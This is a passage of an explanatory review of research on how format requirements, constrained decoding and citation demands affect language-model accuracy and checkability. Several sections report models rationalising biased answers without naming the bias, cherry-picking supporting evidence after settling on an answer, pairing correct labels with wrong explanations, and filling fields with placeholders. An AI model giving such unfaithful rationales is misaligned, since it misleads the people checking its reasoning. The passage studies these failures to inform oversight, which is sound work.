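| JSON | −7.1 / −7.4 | −6.8 / −12.7 | −6.6 / −7.1 |
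| XML | −7.4 / −7.9 | −6.5 / −10.9 | −7.3 / −7.3 |
| Markdown | −3.7 / −6.9 | −4.2 / −10.0 | −5.8 / −10.1 |
| LaTeX | −5.1 / −5.9 | −4.0 / −2.8 | −5.3 / −6.9 |

The evidence is weakest on the science questions, which depend most on factual knowledge. Across the six open-weight models, only 7 of the 48 comparisons on science were significant, compared with 41 of 48 on mathematics. With only 198 science questions, the comparisons could easily have missed a real loss of a few points.

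The scoring method can also exaggerate the loss in accuracy. Lee and colleagues first used software to extract the mathematics answers, but the software often missed correct answers surrounded by formatting. When they had a language model judge the answers instead, the average loss in mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

Formatting also reduced the quality of writing. When Qwen3-32B had to write in LaTeX, a model judge's score for its prose fell from 56.7% to 49.9%. The score fell about as much when the researchers removed the LaTeX commands before judging, so the markup alone didn't explain the drop.

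Most of the newer closed models, which are available only through a company's service, lost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format but software didn't enforce it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 1.2 to 2.5 points on average, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. But when software forced GPT-5.4-nano to write XML, it lost 59 points in mathematics because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues can't tell why the newer models cope better, because the companies don't disclose enough about how they trained them.

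### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To enforce a format, software called a decoder blocks any token that would break the syntax. Many researchers had assumed that this blocking caused the loss of accuracy, because it can keep a model from writing what it otherwise would have.

To separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, Lee and colleagues kept the prompt the same and switched enforcement on and off. Averaged over the open-weight models, accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. The request therefore accounted for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. One likely reason is that asking for a format changed how much reasoning the models wrote out. Formatted answers were shorter than free-text answers 71% of the time,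 and right answers turned into wrong ones most often when the format made the text much shorter or much longer.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, also put most of the loss down to prompts and output formats. They prove that, once a model's reasoning is fixed, enforcement can't lower its chance of giving the right answer in the required format. Let *P* be the probability of that answer without enforcement, and *Z* the product, over its tokens, of the total probability the model gives to permitted tokens at each point. The decoder rescales the permitted tokens so that their probabilities add up to 1, which changes the answer's probability to:

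*P* / *Z*

*Z* is at most 1, so the probability stays the same or rises. The proof assumes that the format permits the right answer, and it counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. It doesn't cover enforcing the format during the reasoning, which could block a good line of thought.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion, that most of the loss comes from enforcing the format rather than asking for it. On 200 GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.9% in free text, 80.5% when asked for JSON and 55.2% when the decoder enforced it. Two other models did better when asked for JSON than in free text, and enforcement then lowered their scores by 1.2 and 4.4 points. Verma tested only three models, so the result doesn't overturn the larger study, but it shows that enforcement can be the main source of lost accuracy for some models. Anyone using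 a structured format would need to measure the effects of both requesting and enforcing it on their own model.

### Filling in the form too early

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, attributes the accuracy loss to "premature serialization", which means making a model write in the required format before it has finished reasoning. On this account, a model that finds a problem easy can reason and format at the same time, but one near its limit can't. Fan suspects that closed models seem unaffected mainly because the tests were too easy for them. On 133 harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON, though that difference could be due to chance.

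Fan's main experiment is unusual because it partly separates the effect of syntax on accuracy from the effect of requiring a particular kind of argument. A long JSON form had fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. Another prompt required the same content in ordinary prose. The table shows accuracy on 100 hard mathematics problems, averaged over three runs.

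| Model | Free reasoning | Required contents in prose | Same contents in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Requiring the two weaker models to lay out the argument in a set way lowered their accuracy by 8 or 9 points, even without any special syntax. Requiring JSON as well seemed to cause a much larger further drop.

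Haiku's large drop is misleading, however, because the model hit the token limit on 49% of its JSON answers. When Fan allowed four times as many tokens, Haiku's accuracy rose to 84.0%, higher than its score in prose, so JSON itself may not lower Haiku's accuracy. GPT-4o-mini is better evidence of JSON's effect, since it never hit the limit and raising the limit barely helped.

Sonnet's apparent immunity is also uncertain. In another batch it scored 93% with the long form, but it scored 60% and 63% when Fan repeated that test later. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the company's service, which outsiders can't check.

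A simpler form, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, reduced accuracy much less. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with it, compared with 59.0% in free text. The loss grew as the form required more, so JSON itself was not the problem. This matters for oversight because a checker can examine the parts of a rationale separately only if the form has more than one field for reasoning.

The effect on knowledge questions varied by subject. The long form raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points on multiple-choice questions about law, apparently because it made the model consider each option in turn, but lowered its accuracy by 13 points on physics questions.

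### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

As a remedy, Fan and Lee et al. both recommend letting the model reason freely before it puts the result into the format. The model can do this in two separate calls or by using a private scratchpad before it writes its visible answer.

On all three reasoning benchmarks, Qwen3-32B scored 6 or 7 points lower with the one-step format than in free text, but slightly higher than in free text with two calls. Across the open-weight models, two calls were significantly more accurate than the one-step format in 42 of 72 comparisons and less accurate in two, but used about twice as many tokens. The scratchpad was more accurate in 43 and less accurate in 11. In Fan's tests, formatting the answer afterwards recovered 87% of the accuracy GPT-4o-mini had lost.

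Qwen3-8B's reformatted science answers scored about 7 points higher than its free-text ones. Either the new layout made correct answers easier for the software to find, or the model changed some of its answers. The difference matters for checking because if the second call can correct wrong answers, it can also introduce errors into correct ones.

### Does it matter that the rationale comes second?

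A model that reasons first has usually reached an answer before it writes the structured rationale. The checker then sees a justification that may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

A valid deductive argument from true premises supports its conclusion no matter how anyone arrived at that conclusion. Mathematicians often guess a result long before they prove it, and a referee needs to check only the proof. Similarly, if a model first recalls that Marie Curie won both her Nobel Prizes before the First World War and only then looks up the dates, the dates support the claim just as well.

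Most factual rationales aren't deductive, though. They offer evidence that makes a conclusion likely, but further evidence can overturn it. So it matters what the writer left out, and a writer who already has a conclusion may look only for evidence that supports it.

Suppose a drug doesn't work, and 20 independent trials each had a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that it does. If someone picked two trials before seeing any results, both would favour the drug 1% of the time. If a model first answered that the drug works, then searched all 20 trials for two to cite in support, it would find them about 61% of the time. The checker would see two real trials and two accurate quotes in either case.

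A model can also write a rationale for almost anything. An early version of Entailer produced a proof for every wrong option it was given, and a translator that rewrites a finished solution for a checker has to justify the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong. A well-organised argument is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked its premises and looked for omissions.

The other loss is information about the model itself. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if it accurately represents the source, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. Suppose a model gives an answer because the user's question hinted at it, then finds a good source that supports it. The citation is correct, and a reader can use it to check whether this answer is true. But it doesn't reveal that a different hint might have produced the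 opposite answer, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the model on the next question.

Reasoning written before the answer isn't necessarily faithful either. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models can rationalise a biased answer without mentioning what biased them. Formatting the reasoning afterwards therefore loses less than it would if free reasoning reliably recorded how the model reached its answer. A developer could also show the free reasoning beside the formatted version, so a checker could look for evidence or doubts that the formatted version left out.

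### Correct labels beside a wrong explanation

One way to tie a rationale to the truth is to include statements that software can verify. Ananthula and Kumarappan tested this with small models that read code, explained it in prose and labelled its properties, such as how its running time grows with input size. Software supplied the correct labels. The training also pushed the models to represent those labels internally while processing the explanation.

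The model labelled the running time of code correctly, but its written explanations were usually wrong. Given code that sorts a list, for example, it chose the right label but wrote that the code "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". Only about 18% of the explanations gave the correct running time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Giving the internal training objective up to 10,000 times as much weight made no difference, because it never rewarded the words the model wrote.

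The models were no larger than GPT-2 and had been deliberately trained on explanations that didn't match the code, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary model would do this. It does show that a checker learns nothing about the prose by confirming the labels beside it. The same could happen with a factual answer if software verifies the dates and quotes but nobody checks the argument connecting them.

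### The cost of trees, proofs and citations

Few experiments appear to have measured how much requiring entailment trees, natural-logic proofs or citations lowers accuracy on factual questions. For trees, the clearest comparison is still Tafjord and colleagues' test of Entailer. They found little or no loss of accuracy on either of their question sets, but they used a model from 2022. For natural logic, ProoFVer matched an ordinary classifier on FEVER, but the two systems differed in more than their output format.

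Some evidence indicates that citations can reduce accuracy. *C²-Cite* (2026) compared models trained on the same data with and without citations, and the models trained with citations gave less accurate answers. The paper suggests that the citation markers disrupted the way the models had learned to write. Its own method, which gives the model more information about what each marker refers to, kept accuracy high.

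*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter format, in which the model has to name a document and quote it word for word after every claim. On questions with evidence from Wikipedia, Qwen3-8B's quotes scored 12.8 out of 100 for how closely they matched the reference evidence when the prompt only asked for quotes. The score rose to 55.1 when the decoder enforced them, which can guarantee that the quotes are real. But enforcement also lowered the quotes' similarity in meaning to the claims they were supposed to support, from 56.6 to 51.6.

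The models also seemed to choose sources partly by position. On biomedical questions with five documents, 81.8% of citations were to the first two. On yes-or-no questions, models often left out citations, which raised their scores when the prompt requested citations but didn't enforce them. Yeginbergen and colleagues report that this advantage vanished when they enforced citations. Citing may have made the answers worse, or the earlier scores may have been misleading.

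Comparisons between research agents can't settle whether requiring citations lowers accuracy, because the models differ in many ways besides how much they cite. *Cited but Not Verified* found that providers whose agents cited more sources had lower factual accuracy. OpenAI's models cited the most and passed 39% to 59% of fact checks, while Claude Opus 4.5 passed 77%. To measure the effect of requiring citations, researchers would need to give the same model the same questions with and without the requirement, and enough space to finish its reasoning both times.
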